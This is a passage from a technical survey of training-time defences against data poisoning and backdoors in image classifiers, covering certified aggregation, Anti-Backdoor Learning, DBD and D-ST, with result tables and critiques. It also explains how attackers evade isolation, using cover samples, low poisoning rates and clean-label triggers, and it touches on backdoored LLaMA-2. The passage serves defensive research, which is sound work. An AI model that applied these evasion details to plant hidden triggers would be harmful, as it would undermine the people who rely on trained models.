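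The later *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and uses each sample in several networks, in a pattern that improves the guarantee. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a task needs n clean samples for accurate predictions, the number of poisoned samples that a training set of N can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n. If this is right, voting over parts is already optimal up to a constant factor, provided that the networks learn from as few samples as possible. For example, if classifying CIFAR-10 needed 1,000 clean images, its training set could tolerate on the order of 50 poisoned ones.

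### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

The certified number of changes is largest when attackers can change only labels. The defender can then trust the images, so it learns features from all of them and divides only the labels among the networks. With 1,000 networks, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 392 label changes on CIFAR-10 at 89.02% accuracy.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one changed label controls a network. They calculate how many label changes each network can withstand, then find the fewest changes that would overturn the vote. With ten networks they certified a median of 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 networks of the same kind. This is still below 392, but it requires far less training. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues,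 one 2025 method for certifying a single network handles only a few hundred training examples, and another gives bounds that become useless after a few training steps. None of these label certificates covers a backdoor attack that places a trigger in the training images.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DP-SGD or a partitioned ensemble with random noise on the test image. The resulting certificate covers both a number of added or deleted training images and a small change to the test image, so it does not depend on the trigger being harmless to a clean model. The DP-SGD version requires training many models to estimate the vote, and the added robustness can again lower accuracy.

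Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a small random sample of the data and add noise to the training and test images. The sampling leaves few poisoned images in any one model's data, and the noise hides small alterations in those that remain. They trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. On a version of MNIST with only the digits 1 and 7, more than 45% of test images had a certified correct answer at a poisoning rate of 2%, whereas an earlier method, which adds noise without sampling, certified almost none beyond 0.5%.

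That improves on the earlier method, but a classifier that always answers "1" would do about as well, since it is right on roughly half the test images and no poisoning can change its answer. The certificate also covers only attacks that alter each image by a distance of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of that size. The four-pixel trigger that Du and colleagues used has a distance of 2, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

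## Isolating quickly learned samples and unlearning them

Clipping gradients or dividing the data among many networks weakens the influence of every sample, even though most samples are clean. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, targets only a few samples. It trains a network for a while, picks out the 1% of images with the lowest loss, and later makes the network unlearn them. This works only if the network learns poisoned samples before most benign ones.

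### How quickly a network learns a trigger

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn and trained a WideResNet-16-1, a fairly small image network, normally. In the first few epochs, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on benign ones under all nine attacks. Under six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The slower three were SIG; feature collision (FC), which optimises images so that their features resemble those of another class; and the latent backdoor attack (LBA), which targets the network's hidden layers.

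A fixed patch is easier to learn than natural features, which vary between images. Li and colleagues argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn would succeed less often or need more poisoned images. They also found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster for stronger attacks and higher poisoning rates. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) measures a model's vulnerability in a similar way, by how steeply the loss on backdoor samples falls as the model gradually learns them.

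*BackdoorBench* reports exceptions to this pattern, in which the loss on training images poisoned with the BadNets patch was no lower than on clean ones.

Li and colleagues reject deleting all images with a low loss after, say, five epochs. The average loss of the poisoned images is low by then, but some still have a high loss, and the Trojan attack and the Dynamic attack (the paper's name for IAB, which gives each image its own trigger pattern) can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Waiting longer does not help, since many benign images also have a low loss after about 20 epochs.

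### Holding benign samples at a threshold

ABL therefore changes the loss during the first 20 epochs to keep the two groups apart. In place of the ordinary average it minimises

L = average over all samples of [ sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ ]

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on one sample and γ is a threshold, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5. The sign is +1 when the loss is above γ, so training lowers it, and −1 when the loss is below γ, so training raises it. They call this local gradient ascent.

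A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. If that probability is 55% for a picture of an airplane, training raises it, and if it is 70%, training lowers it. Benign images therefore tend to stay near the threshold.

The same rule applies to poisoned images, but it has little effect on most of them because their loss falls so fast. The gradient of cross-entropy probably helps, because it shrinks as the probability of the labelled class rises. If p is that probability, the derivative of the loss with respect to the class's score is p − 1. Its size is 0.39 at a probability of 61% but only 0.001 at 99.9%, so the ascent barely changes the model's output on an image that passes the threshold quickly and reaches near-certainty.

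After 20 epochs, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. In a test with the BadNets patch, all 500 were poisoned, compared with only 26% without the threshold. Higher thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 widened the gap in loss between poisoned and clean images, although training fluctuated more at 1.5. Isolating after 10, 30 or 40 epochs also worked, with slightly worse results overall.

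Li and colleagues compared the isolation step with two existing detection methods that look for clusters or outliers in the features. Both methods detected BadNets and Trojan images reliably but did poorly on four other attacks. Flooding, a technique for reducing overfitting, worked almost as well as local gradient ascent. Its loss, |ℓ − γ| + γ, has the same gradient as local gradient ascent when applied to each sample separately.

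All of these choices depend on a measurement at one point in training. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) instead select training data by the network's uncertainty about each sample, summed over training. They report that this works better than using the uncertainty at a single epoch.

### Why 500 images can undo 5,000

By this point the network has already learned the backdoor, and the threshold has held back its accuracy on benign images. ABL next trains on the full data set in the ordinary way for 60 epochs, which restores the accuracy and leaves the backdoor in place. For the last 20 epochs it uses a small step size and a different loss, which Li and colleagues call global gradient ascent because no threshold limits it:

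L = (average of ℓ over the other 99%) − (average of ℓ over the isolated 1%)

Minimising this keeps the loss low on 49,500 images while raising it on the 500 isolated ones. But if 5,000 images were poisoned, 4,500 of them remain among the 49,500 with their false labels.

Li and colleagues explain that such a small set works because the backdoor depends on one target class. All the poisoned images share the same link between the trigger and that class, so breaking the link on some of them weakens it on the rest.

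The second reason is that the formula averages each term separately, so an isolated image counts 99 times as much as any other image. The remaining 4,500 poisoned images make up only one eleventh of the first average, while the isolated images make up all of the second. If the patch affects every poisoned image equally, forgetting it enough to raise each one's loss by 1 raises the first average by 0.09 and the second by 1. Because the formula subtracts the second average, training favours forgetting the patch, even though nine tenths of the poisoned images still reinforce it.

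This reasoning is weaker for the Dynamic attack, because forgetting 500 individual patterns may not affect the others. It also does not directly apply to an all-to-all attack, which has no single target class.

Unlearning can be fast. In one run against BadNets, a single pass over the isolated images lowered attack success from 100% to 15.84%, and a second lowered it to 0.30%. Benign accuracy fell from 93.24% to 91.88%. After two more passes, the average loss on triggered test images exceeded 19, and it could have kept rising because cross-entropy has no maximum. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Shift the Trigger* that gradient ascent therefore has no natural stopping point.

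Too much gradient ascent can damage the model. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that ascent on examples containing the real trigger removed backdoors well from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but continued training made the results unstable. In experiments with reconstructed triggers, ascent often removed the backdoor but substantially reduced benign accuracy.

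Even when the attack success rate is low, the trigger can also cause the model to predict a new wrong class. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains this using the gradient of the loss. For any class k other than the target, the derivative of the loss with respect to the class's score is p_k, the probability of that class. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the target's score and raises all the others, with the largest increase for the most probable of them.

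If a trigger makes a two-class classifier label film reviews "positive", unlearning that label is equivalent to learning "negative" for reviews with the trigger, as Zhao and colleagues show. The classifier may then label a truly positive review "negative" when it contains the trigger. The attack success rate does not count such errors because it excludes inputs from the target class.

Chapagain and colleagues give an example from a related unlearning method, negative preference optimisation, applied to the language model LLaMA-2. It reduced the share of triggered negative reviews labelled "positive" to 5.96%, but the model classified only 66.89% of all triggered reviews correctly, compared with 78.99% for a model retrained on clean data alone. The 66.89% figure is an average of three runs that differed widely. Li and colleagues report only benign accuracy and attack success, not robust accuracy,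 which would show whether ABL has the same effect on triggered images.

### The original results

Li and colleagues tested ABL on CIFAR-10 against the nine attacks above and a composite attack (CBA), which builds its trigger by mixing features of ordinary images. The poisoning rate was 10% and the isolation rate 1%. The last column gives the floor calculated from each model's accuracy.

| Attack | Benign accuracy with ABL | Attack success with ABL | Attack success from errors alone |
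|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 86.11% | 3.04% | 1.5% |
| Trojan | 87.46% | 3.81% | 1.4% |
| Blend | 84.06% | 16.23% | 1.8% |
| Dynamic | 85.34% | 18.46% | 1.6% |
| SIG | 88.27% | 0.09% | 1.3% |
| Label-consistent | 89.03% | 0% | 1.2% |
| FC | 82.36% | 0.08% | 2.0% |
| DFST (changes the image's style) | 79.78% | 5.33% | 2.2% |
| LBA | 80.52% | 0.06% | 2.2% |
| CBA | 84.66% | 29.81% | 1.7% |
| Average | 84.76% | 7.69% | 1.7% |

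Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 97.73%. ABL removed most of the backdoor in every case, but Blend, Dynamic and CBA still succeeded 16% to 30% of the time, far more than errors would explain. Blend also succeeded 24.59% of the time on GTSRB (German traffic signs), where the average was 7.27%, and 21.42% of the time on a subset of ImageNet, where the average was 6.00%.

How quickly the network learns a trigger does not predict these results well. SIG, FC and LBA were the slowest to learn, yet ABL reduced the attack success rate of all three to below 0.1%. Blend and Dynamic reached almost zero loss within two epochs, but ABL only partly removed them. ABL needs only 500 suitable images, so it can succeed even when most poisoned samples are slow to learn. Unlearning those 500 must also stop the trigger from working on every other image, and this may be the step that is incomplete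 against Dynamic.

Li and colleagues suspect that Blend and SIG are harder to isolate and unlearn because their triggers merge with the background and resemble patterns found in clean images. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation for Blend but not for SIG.

Average benign accuracy was 83.55% without a defence and 84.76% with ABL. However, only the defended models were trained with data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and the erasure of small squares), which usually raises accuracy. The undefended models were trained without it because it hinders the backdoor. Augmentation could therefore account for the higher accuracy and perhaps for some of the fall in attack success.

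The abstract's claim that ABL matches training on clean data is also too strong for CIFAR-10. An undefended model trained on clean data reached 89.12% accuracy, 4.4 points above ABL's average on poisoned data.

### How many images to isolate

Isolating more images captures more of the poisoned ones, so attack success falls further. It also captures more benign images, and unlearning those lowers accuracy. Li and colleagues varied the isolation rate from 1% to 20% and found this trade-off across six attacks. Rates below 5% worked reasonably well.

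At a poisoning rate of 10%, an isolation rate of 20% means unlearning 10,000 images, of which at least 5,000 are benign. A smaller set may also contain benign images, since Zhao and Wressnegger found that some benign samples end training with about as low a loss as poisoned ones. *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (2024) presents a method for fine-tuning vision transformers that unlearns high-confidence images at a rate that changes during training. The method does not need an isolated set that is precise or fixed in size.

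Li and colleagues also raised the poisoning rate to 50% and 70% while keeping the isolation rate at 1%. The last row of the table follows from the formula for global gradient ascent. It compares the weight of the isolated images with that of the poisoned images left in the other 99%, assuming that all the isolated images are poisoned.

| Attack success with ABL | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
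|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.04% | 4.98% | 5.02% |
| Trojan | 3.81% | 16.11% | 29.29% |
| Blend | 16.23% | 27.28% | 62.28% |
| Dynamic | 18.46% | 25.74% | 69.36% |
| Weight of isolated images against remaining poisoned ones | 11 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |

At higher poisoning rates, the isolated images become less useful for unlearning and the backdoor survives more often. The exception is BadNets, which uses a fixed patch: ABL can still remove its backdoor when 70% of the images are poisoned. At 50% poisoning, benign accuracy was between 61% and 71%, about two to five points below the undefended models. Li and colleagues say that nobody should train on a data set with 70% poisoning.

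### Unlearning compared with retraining

A defender who has isolated suspicious images could discard them and train a new model on the rest. Li and colleagues compared this and several other alternatives on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch. They isolated 20% of the data because most of the alternatives fail when only 1% is isolated.

| Method | Benign accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.43% | 100% |
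| Fine-tune all layers on the remaining images | 83.64% | 99.12% |
| Shuffle the labels of the isolated images | 83.76% | 30.23% |
| Relabel the isolated images with a model trained on the rest | 84.38% | 21.26% |
| Discard the isolated images and retrain from scratch | 86.02% | 11.21% |
| ABL | 86.11% | 3.04% |

Retraining matches ABL's accuracy but leaves a higher attack success rate. Classification errors alone would give a rate of about 1.6%, so some poisoned images probably remained in the data. However, the comparison may favour ABL, because its two figures are identical to those from the main experiment, which used an isolation rate of 1%. An isolation rate of 20% would have lowered ABL's accuracy.

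The advantage of unlearning is clearest when the isolated set is small. After only 1% of the data was discarded, retraining left attack success at 100%, because the model could still learn the trigger from the 4,500 poisoned images that remained. Retraining works only if nearly every poisoned image is removed, though it can tolerate losing some benign ones. ABL can miss most of the poisoned images, but the few images it isolates have to be poisoned.

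### When the isolated images are benign

ABL isolates a fixed number of images, whether or not the network has learned the poisoned ones first. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned images ABL finds on CIFAR-10 in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*. They isolated 5% of the data after ten epochs and used three attacks: a patch, a clean-label attack with a high-frequency pattern, and a blended overlay with cover samples. Cover samples have the trigger but keep their correct labels, so they teach the network to ignore the trigger and slow its learning of the backdoor.

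| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success without a defence | Poisoned images that ABL isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% | 100% | 95% |
| Patch | 0.3% | 99% | 2% |
| High-frequency pattern | 5% | 99% | 93% |
| High-frequency pattern | 0.3% | 70% | 1% |
| Overlay with cover samples | 5% | 82% | 0% |
| Overlay with cover samples | 0.3% | 51% | 0% |

A random 5% of the data would contain about 5% of the poisoned images, so at the lower poisoning rate ABL did worse than chance. The patch still almost always succeeded at 0.3%. This contradicts the argument that networks always learn strong attacks early, since a trigger can become fully effective by the end of training without standing out at the start. An attacker can also evade isolation by using cover samples, which requires changing only the data.

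ABL can still work at some low poisoning rates. In the original tests at 1% poisoning and 1% isolation, it limited attack success to 3.01% for BadNets and 13.36% for Dynamic. But at 0.3% poisoning, only 150 images in CIFAR-10 are poisoned, so an isolated set of 500 would include at least 350 benign images even if the ranking were perfect.

In the extreme case, the data set is unpoisoned and every isolated image is benign. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022) ran ABL on clean CIFAR-10 in *Trap and Replace*, a paper on a different defence. The model reached 72.72% accuracy, compared with 89.81% for normal training. The isolated images are those the network has learned best, so they are probably typical of their classes, and driving the network away from their labels would also harm its recognition of similar images. HARVEY uses this damage deliberately, unlearning benign samples to build a reference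 model.

Li and colleagues had reported a much smaller drop in accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, from 89.12% to 88.41%. Wang and colleagues believe the original test used different settings for clean data, whereas their own test kept the settings recommended for poisoned data. If so, their figure is more relevant to a defender, who has to use the same settings whether or not the data is poisoned. Other re-runs of ABL on poisoned data also give results quite different from the original ones.

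## Learning features without labels

Anti-Backdoor Learning fails when the network does not learn the poisoned images early, which an attacker can arrange with cover samples or a low poisoning rate. The decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD) of Huang and colleagues does not depend on learning speed. It trains the feature extractor without labels, then uses all the labels to train a small classifier on top of the features. Finally, it trains the whole network using the half of the labels that best match this classifier's predictions.

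### Where poisoned images lie among the features

Huang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 with labels and another without, both on poisoned CIFAR-10. They then plotted the features with t-SNE, which shows each image as a point on a flat map and tries to keep images with similar features close together. The poisoned images formed their own cluster after training with labels, but lay near images of their true class after training without them. For example, a frog with a trigger patch lay among the other frogs. The pattern was the same for BadNets and the label-consistent attack.

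Ordinary training pushes the network to give a patched frog and a patched ship similar features, because both are labeled "airplane". Training without labels removes that pressure.

Maps of this kind distort distances, and these cover only two attacks. In a stronger test, Huang and colleagues replaced the label-free feature extractor with one trained with labels and left the rest of DBD unchanged. Attack success was then between 98% and 100% for all four attacks they tried, so the defence depends on learning the features without labels.

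### Matching two views of one image

For the label-free training, DBD uses SimCLR, a standard self-supervised method. SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of every image in a batch and trains the network to give them similar features. For views i and j of the same image, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ) / τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ) / τ) ]

Here z is the list of features for a view, sim is the cosine similarity between two lists, τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences in similarity affect the loss, and the sum runs over every other view in the batch. A batch of 512 images gives 1,024 views, so the network must pick each view's partner from 1,023 candidates. If all the candidates are equally similar to the view, the loss is log 1,023, or about 6.9.

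Strong alterations (random cropping and resizing, flipping, colour distortion and blurring) force the network to rely on content that survives them, such as the shape of a frog. A small patch is a poor clue for matching views because it often falls outside one of the two crops or changes colour between them. Huang and colleagues got similar results with two other self-supervised methods, MoCo-V2 and BYOL.

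### A loss for doubtful labels

DBD next freezes the feature extractor and trains only the final layers for ten epochs, using all the images with their given labels. If the features place a patched frog among the frogs, its "airplane" label looks like an ordinary labelling mistake. Huang and colleagues therefore use symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed for mislabelled data, which comes from *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019).

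Let pₖ be the probability that the network gives to class k, and let qₖ be 1 for the labelled class y and 0 for every other class. Ordinary cross-entropy is −Σ qₖ log pₖ, which comes to −log p_y. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two:

ℓ_RCE = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

This needs the logarithm of zero, which is infinite, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a negative constant A. The labelled class contributes nothing, because log 1 is zero, and the other classes add up to

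ℓ_RCE = −A × (1 − p_y)

Symmetric cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the two losses, α × ℓ_CE + β × ℓ_RCE. DBD uses α = 0.1 and β = 1, the weights that Wang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, where they also set A = −4. The table shows three cases with these values. The "pull" is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the labelled class's score, and it measures how strongly the image pulls the network towards its label.

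| Image | Probability of its label | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Symmetric cross-entropy | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear frog labelled "frog" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Unclear frog labelled "frog" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Patched frog labelled "airplane" | 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.96 | 4.42 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

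Of the three examples, the patched frog has the most influence on training under ordinary cross-entropy but the least under symmetric cross-entropy. Training with symmetric cross-entropy therefore adjusts the classifier mainly to fit unclear images, and does little to fit a label that contradicts the picture. The poisoned image's loss stays high, as the next step of DBD requires.

This benefit comes from the training, not the ranking. Both losses fall as the label's probability rises, so for any one trained network they rank the images in the same order.

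Wang and colleagues also prove that the reverse term tolerates wrong labels. Added up over all K possible labels, an image's reverse cross-entropy is always −A(K − 1), whatever the network predicts. If a random share η of the labels is wrong, the average loss is therefore

(1 − ηK / (K − 1)) × (average loss on correct labels) + a constant

The network that minimises the loss on correct labels also minimises this one if η is below 1 − 1/K, which is 90% for ten classes. A similar result holds, under stricter conditions, when some classes are mislabelled more often than others. Both results assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the image's class. A trigger breaks this assumption because it marks exactly the images with false labels. If the frozen features still encode the trigger, the classifier can learn it under this loss too.

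### Training on half of the labels

DBD now ranks all the images by loss. The half with the lowest loss keep their labels, the other half lose theirs, and the whole network, including the feature extractor, trains on both halves with MixMatch, a semi-supervised method. MixMatch guesses a label for each unlabelled image from the network's own predictions, blends images and labels in the manner of Mixup, and minimises

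L = (average cross-entropy on labelled images) + λ × (average squared difference between predictions and guessed labels on unlabelled images)

with λ = 15 on CIFAR-10. This takes 190 epochs, and DBD repeats the ranking after each one, so an image can regain its label.

Suppose a defence removes the label "airplane" from a patched picture of a frog. The network probably predicts "frog" and then trains on the picture with that label. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024), which presents another defence that ends with semi-supervised training, credits this kind of relabelling with raising benign accuracy. Relabelling should also weaken the backdoor, because the patched frog then acts as a cover sample and trains the network to ignore the patch.

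Huang and colleagues counted the poisoned images that remained in the 25,000-image labelled half of CIFAR-10. They found 8 of 2,500 for BadNets, 6 of 2,500 for Blend, 38 of 2,500 for WaNet and 13 of 1,250 for the label-consistent attack.

### The original results

These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on a 30-class subset of ImageNet. The poisoning rate was 5%, except for the label-consistent attack, where it was 2.5%. The last column gives the floor calculated from each defended model's accuracy.

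| Data and attack | Undefended: accuracy / attack success | DBD: accuracy / attack success | Attack success from errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 94.92% / 100% | 92.41% / 0.96% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 94.14% / 98.25% | 92.18% / 1.73% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 94.29% / 98.64% | 91.20% / 0.39% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent, weaker | 94.90% / 99.33% | 89.67% / 0.01% | 1.1% |
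| CIFAR-10, label-consistent, stronger | 94.82% / 99.19% | 91.45% / 0.34% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 80.23% / 90.49% | 80.99% / 0.26% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet subset, Blend | 82.07% / 95.57% | 81.63% / 0.16% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet subset, WaNet | 80.98% / 96.22% | 82.05% / 0.33% | 0.6% |

By these figures, DBD removes every backdoor completely or almost completely. The 0.01% in the fourth row is one triggered image out of 9,000, so this model probably avoids the target class when the patch is present.

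Huang and colleagues write that accuracy falls by less than 2% under dirty-label attacks, but on CIFAR-10 this is true only for Blend. Accuracy drops by 2.5 points for BadNets, 3.1 for WaNet, and 5.2 for the weaker label-consistent attack. There is no clear loss on the ImageNet subset, although its test set has only 1,500 images, so one percentage point is 15 images.

DBD also worked when Huang and colleagues varied the attack. Attack success stayed below 1.5% for patches one to four pixels wide and for patches in five positions, and DBD still prevented the backdoor at a poisoning rate of 20%. On a 30-class set of face photographs, it kept the success rates of three attacks at or below 0.17% but lowered accuracy by up to 2.1 points.

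### Where accuracy is lost and regained

Huang and colleagues also tested partial versions of DBD on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives accuracy and attack success.

| Attack | Frozen label-free features, cross-entropy | Frozen label-free features, symmetric cross-entropy | The same, with final layers then tuned on the low-loss half | Full DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.25% / 5.20% | 82.34% / 5.12% | 78.94% / 4.02% | 92.41% / 0.96% |
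| Blend | 81.85% / 12.19% | 82.30% / 6.24% | 78.78% / 3.70% | 92.18% / 1.73% |
| WaNet | 80.29% / 9.48% | 81.15% / 7.08% | 78.51% / 5.87% | 91.20% / 0.39% |
| Label-consistent | 82.08% / 5.87% | 81.81% / 5.43% | 77.44% / 1.44% | 91.45% / 0.34% |

Most of the protection comes from learning the features without labels. If the feature extractor is then frozen, attack success stays at 12% or less even when the final layers are trained with ordinary cross-entropy on all the labels, including the false ones. But accuracy falls to about 82%, about 13 points below an undefended model, because features learned without labels do not separate the classes as well, and training the final layers cannot improve them.

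Symmetric cross-entropy halves the attack success rate for Blend but barely changes it for BadNets. The choice among losses for mislabelled data does not seem to matter much, since two others gave similar results in full DBD.

Discarding the high-loss half lowers accuracy by another three to four points, because that half contains many correctly labelled images that are hard to classify. MixMatch then raises accuracy by 13 or 14 points. This step both unfreezes the feature extractor and brings back the discarded images without their labels, and the experiment does not show how much each change contributes. After this step, accuracy has recovered about ten of the 13 points lost by freezing the features.

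### Triggers that survive the alterations

Even without labels, a network can learn the trigger, because detecting it can help match two views of the same image. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a batch of 512 images contains about 26 with the trigger, or 52 views. For a triggered view, a network that detected only the trigger could narrow the search for the matching view from 1,023 candidates to 51, which would lower the loss from 6.9 to 3.9. Training therefore favours features that represent the trigger if it remains visible after cropping and colour distortion.

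In the later steps of DBD, the classifier would then learn to predict "airplane" for the cluster of triggered images, since all of them have that label. These images would have low loss, so they would keep their labels, and the final training would teach the backdoor to the whole network.

*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a self-supervised model by adding a patch to a small fraction of the unlabelled images. If the patch appears mainly on airplanes, the network can learn it as a sign of an airplane without seeing a label. The attacker alters only the data, although Huang and colleagues set this work aside on the grounds that it requires control over other parts of the training. Researchers have since begun to study how to protect feature extractors trained without labels, and *DEFUSE* (2026)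 is a recent example.

The alterations should remove Blend less easily than a patch, because every crop keeps part of the overlay. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran DBD on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, the unlabelled half contained 42% of the Blend images, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. The other 2,903 kept their false labels, which raised the poisoning rate among labelled images to 11.6%. Huang and colleagues had found only six Blend images that kept their false labels. They used the same overlay at the same opacity but half the poisoning rate, so the overlay alone cannot explain the difference. A later section compares these runs.

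### When the labels are correct

A clean-label attack has no false labels for DBD to remove. An airplane image with a trigger and the label "airplane" lies among the other airplanes in feature space, so it has a low loss and keeps its label. Even if DBD removes the label, MixMatch will guess "airplane" and restore the link between the trigger and the class.

DBD nevertheless stopped the label-consistent attack in the original tests. Huang and colleagues explain that this attack first distorts its images so that a network confuses them with other classes, and the distorted images therefore scatter across the feature space as relabelled ones do. This explanation applies only to clean-label attacks that disguise the content of their images.

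In Guo and colleagues' dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, DBD removed the labels of 97% to 100% of the poisoned images, even with the low poisoning rates and cover samples that defeated ABL. Against the high-frequency pattern, it removed 64% at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and only 30% at 5%. At the 5% rate, 1,750 of the 2,500 poisoned images kept their labels and made up 7% of the labelled half. DBD failed to stop this attack. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes the same weakness in self-supervised and semi-supervised defences generally and gives SIG, the attack with faint stripes, as an example.

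The count of 13 label-consistent images in the original tests may also be low partly because the target class was "cat". Wang and colleagues found that cats are among the hardest CIFAR-10 images to learn when some labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues report that 732 of the 2,250 images labelled "cat" with the highest loss were poisoned. That is 33%, compared with 25% of all images with that label, so the loss hardly distinguished poisoned cats from clean ones. Both counts would make sense if few cats of any kind were in the low-loss half. With an easier target class, such as "airplane", many more poisoned images might have kept their labels.

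Dirty-label attacks can also include correctly labelled poison. Zhao and Wressnegger chose their poisoned images at random from all ten classes, so about 500 of the 5,000 were already airplanes, the target class. They observe that such images keep a low loss and can reintroduce the backdoor. In their BadNets test, 727 patched images kept their labels, and most of them may be airplanes.

### Keeping half whatever the poisoning rate

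DBD keeps the labels of half the training images, whether 20% of the images are poisoned or none are. On CIFAR-10, at least 22,500 benign images lose their labels at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 25,000 lose them when no images are poisoned. MixMatch makes up for much of the lost label information, and Huang and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly high even when only 30% of the images kept their labels. They warn that keeping too many labels can include poisoned images among the labelled ones and recreate the backdoor.

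Keeping the labels on a fixed half of the data is safe only if at least half the data consists of benign images that are easier to classify than the poisoned ones. This is less likely with many classes. Zhao and Wressnegger found that on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, DBD removed the labels of at most 4% of the dirty-label poisoned images when the poisoning rate was 10%. The rest stayed in the labelled half and made up between 19% and 20% of it.

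Zhao and Wressnegger attribute this to the difficulty of learning benign features, which leaves the losses of benign and poisoned images mixed together. The label counts may also contribute. Relabelling 10,000 images gives the target class about 10,450 labels, while every other class has about 450. A classifier that cannot tell what an image shows minimises its loss by giving the target class a probability of around 10%, because about a tenth of all images have that label. Many benign images may get a lower probability for their own label, and they would then rank behind the poisoned ones even if the features contained no information about the trigger.

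Zhao and Wressnegger argue that the reverse term in symmetric cross-entropy is mainly responsible for separating poisoned images from clean ones, and that adding ordinary cross-entropy makes the separation less clear. They repeated DBD on CIFAR-10 with reverse cross-entropy alone for three attacks. The poisoning rates left in the labelled half were 1.04%, 4.17% and 6.64%, with attack success rates of 8.26%, 53.25% and 96.83%, so a few percent of poison can still produce a working backdoor. Since the choice of loss cannot change the order of the images for a given network, any improvement over symmetric cross-entropy must come from the training or from chance differences between runs.

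In *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025) treat the true label of every image as unknown, which avoids a fixed division. Their method, VIBE, alternates between inferring a probable clean label for each image and updating the classifier by gradient descent. It infers the labels by solving an optimal transport problem, which finds the best overall match between images and classes. VIBE can also start from self-supervised features, as DBD does, but without deciding in advance how many labels to trust.

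## Splitting by sensitivity to image transformations

DBD trains its feature extractor without labels, even though most of them are correct. Distinguishment and Secure Training (D-ST), which Chen, Wu and Wang proposed in 2022, first identifies images whose labels the defender can probably trust, then uses those labels to train the extractor. To find these images, it rotates and shifts each training image and measures how much the image's features change.

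Chen, Wu and Wang treat "secure training from scratch" and backdoor removal, or repair, as separate paradigms. They describe DBD as the first method for secure training and group ABL with the removal methods, presumably because the network in ABL learns the backdoor before unlearning it. *BackdoorBench* instead classifies ABL, DBD and D-ST as defences that act during training.

### Measuring sensitivity

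In a backdoored network, the features of poisoned images form their own cluster. Chen, Wu and Wang suggest that the network overfits to the trigger, which varies much less between images than the objects do. When they rotated the poisoned images, the cluster broke up and each image's features moved close to those of its true class. The features of clean images changed much less.

They measure the sensitivity of an image x as

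Δ(x) = ‖ f(x) − f(R(x)) ‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features that the network computes just before its final layer, a list of 512 numbers in a ResNet-18. R(x) is the same image after a random rotation of less than 180 degrees and an affine transformation, here a horizontal and vertical shift. The formula adds up the squared changes in all the features.

Suppose there are only two features, and that triggered images cluster around (0, 10) and ordinary frogs around (8, 0). If rotation moves a patched frog from (0, 10) to (7, 1), its sensitivity is 7² + 9², or 130. An ordinary frog that rotation moves from (8, 0) to (7, 1) has a sensitivity of only 2.

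*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) proposed flipping or scaling each test image before classifying it, because a fixed trigger may fail once its position or appearance changes. D-ST later applied this idea to the training images, before training the final model.

The network that supplies the features needs only two epochs of ordinary training on the poisoned data. By then it assigns more than 90% of the poisoned training images to the target class. Chen, Wu and Wang leave out data augmentation during this training because it would hinder the backdoor, as does BackdoorBench's later implementation, *defense.d_st*. Random crops and flips would probably also make the network recognise the trigger in more positions, so the rotation would change the features less.

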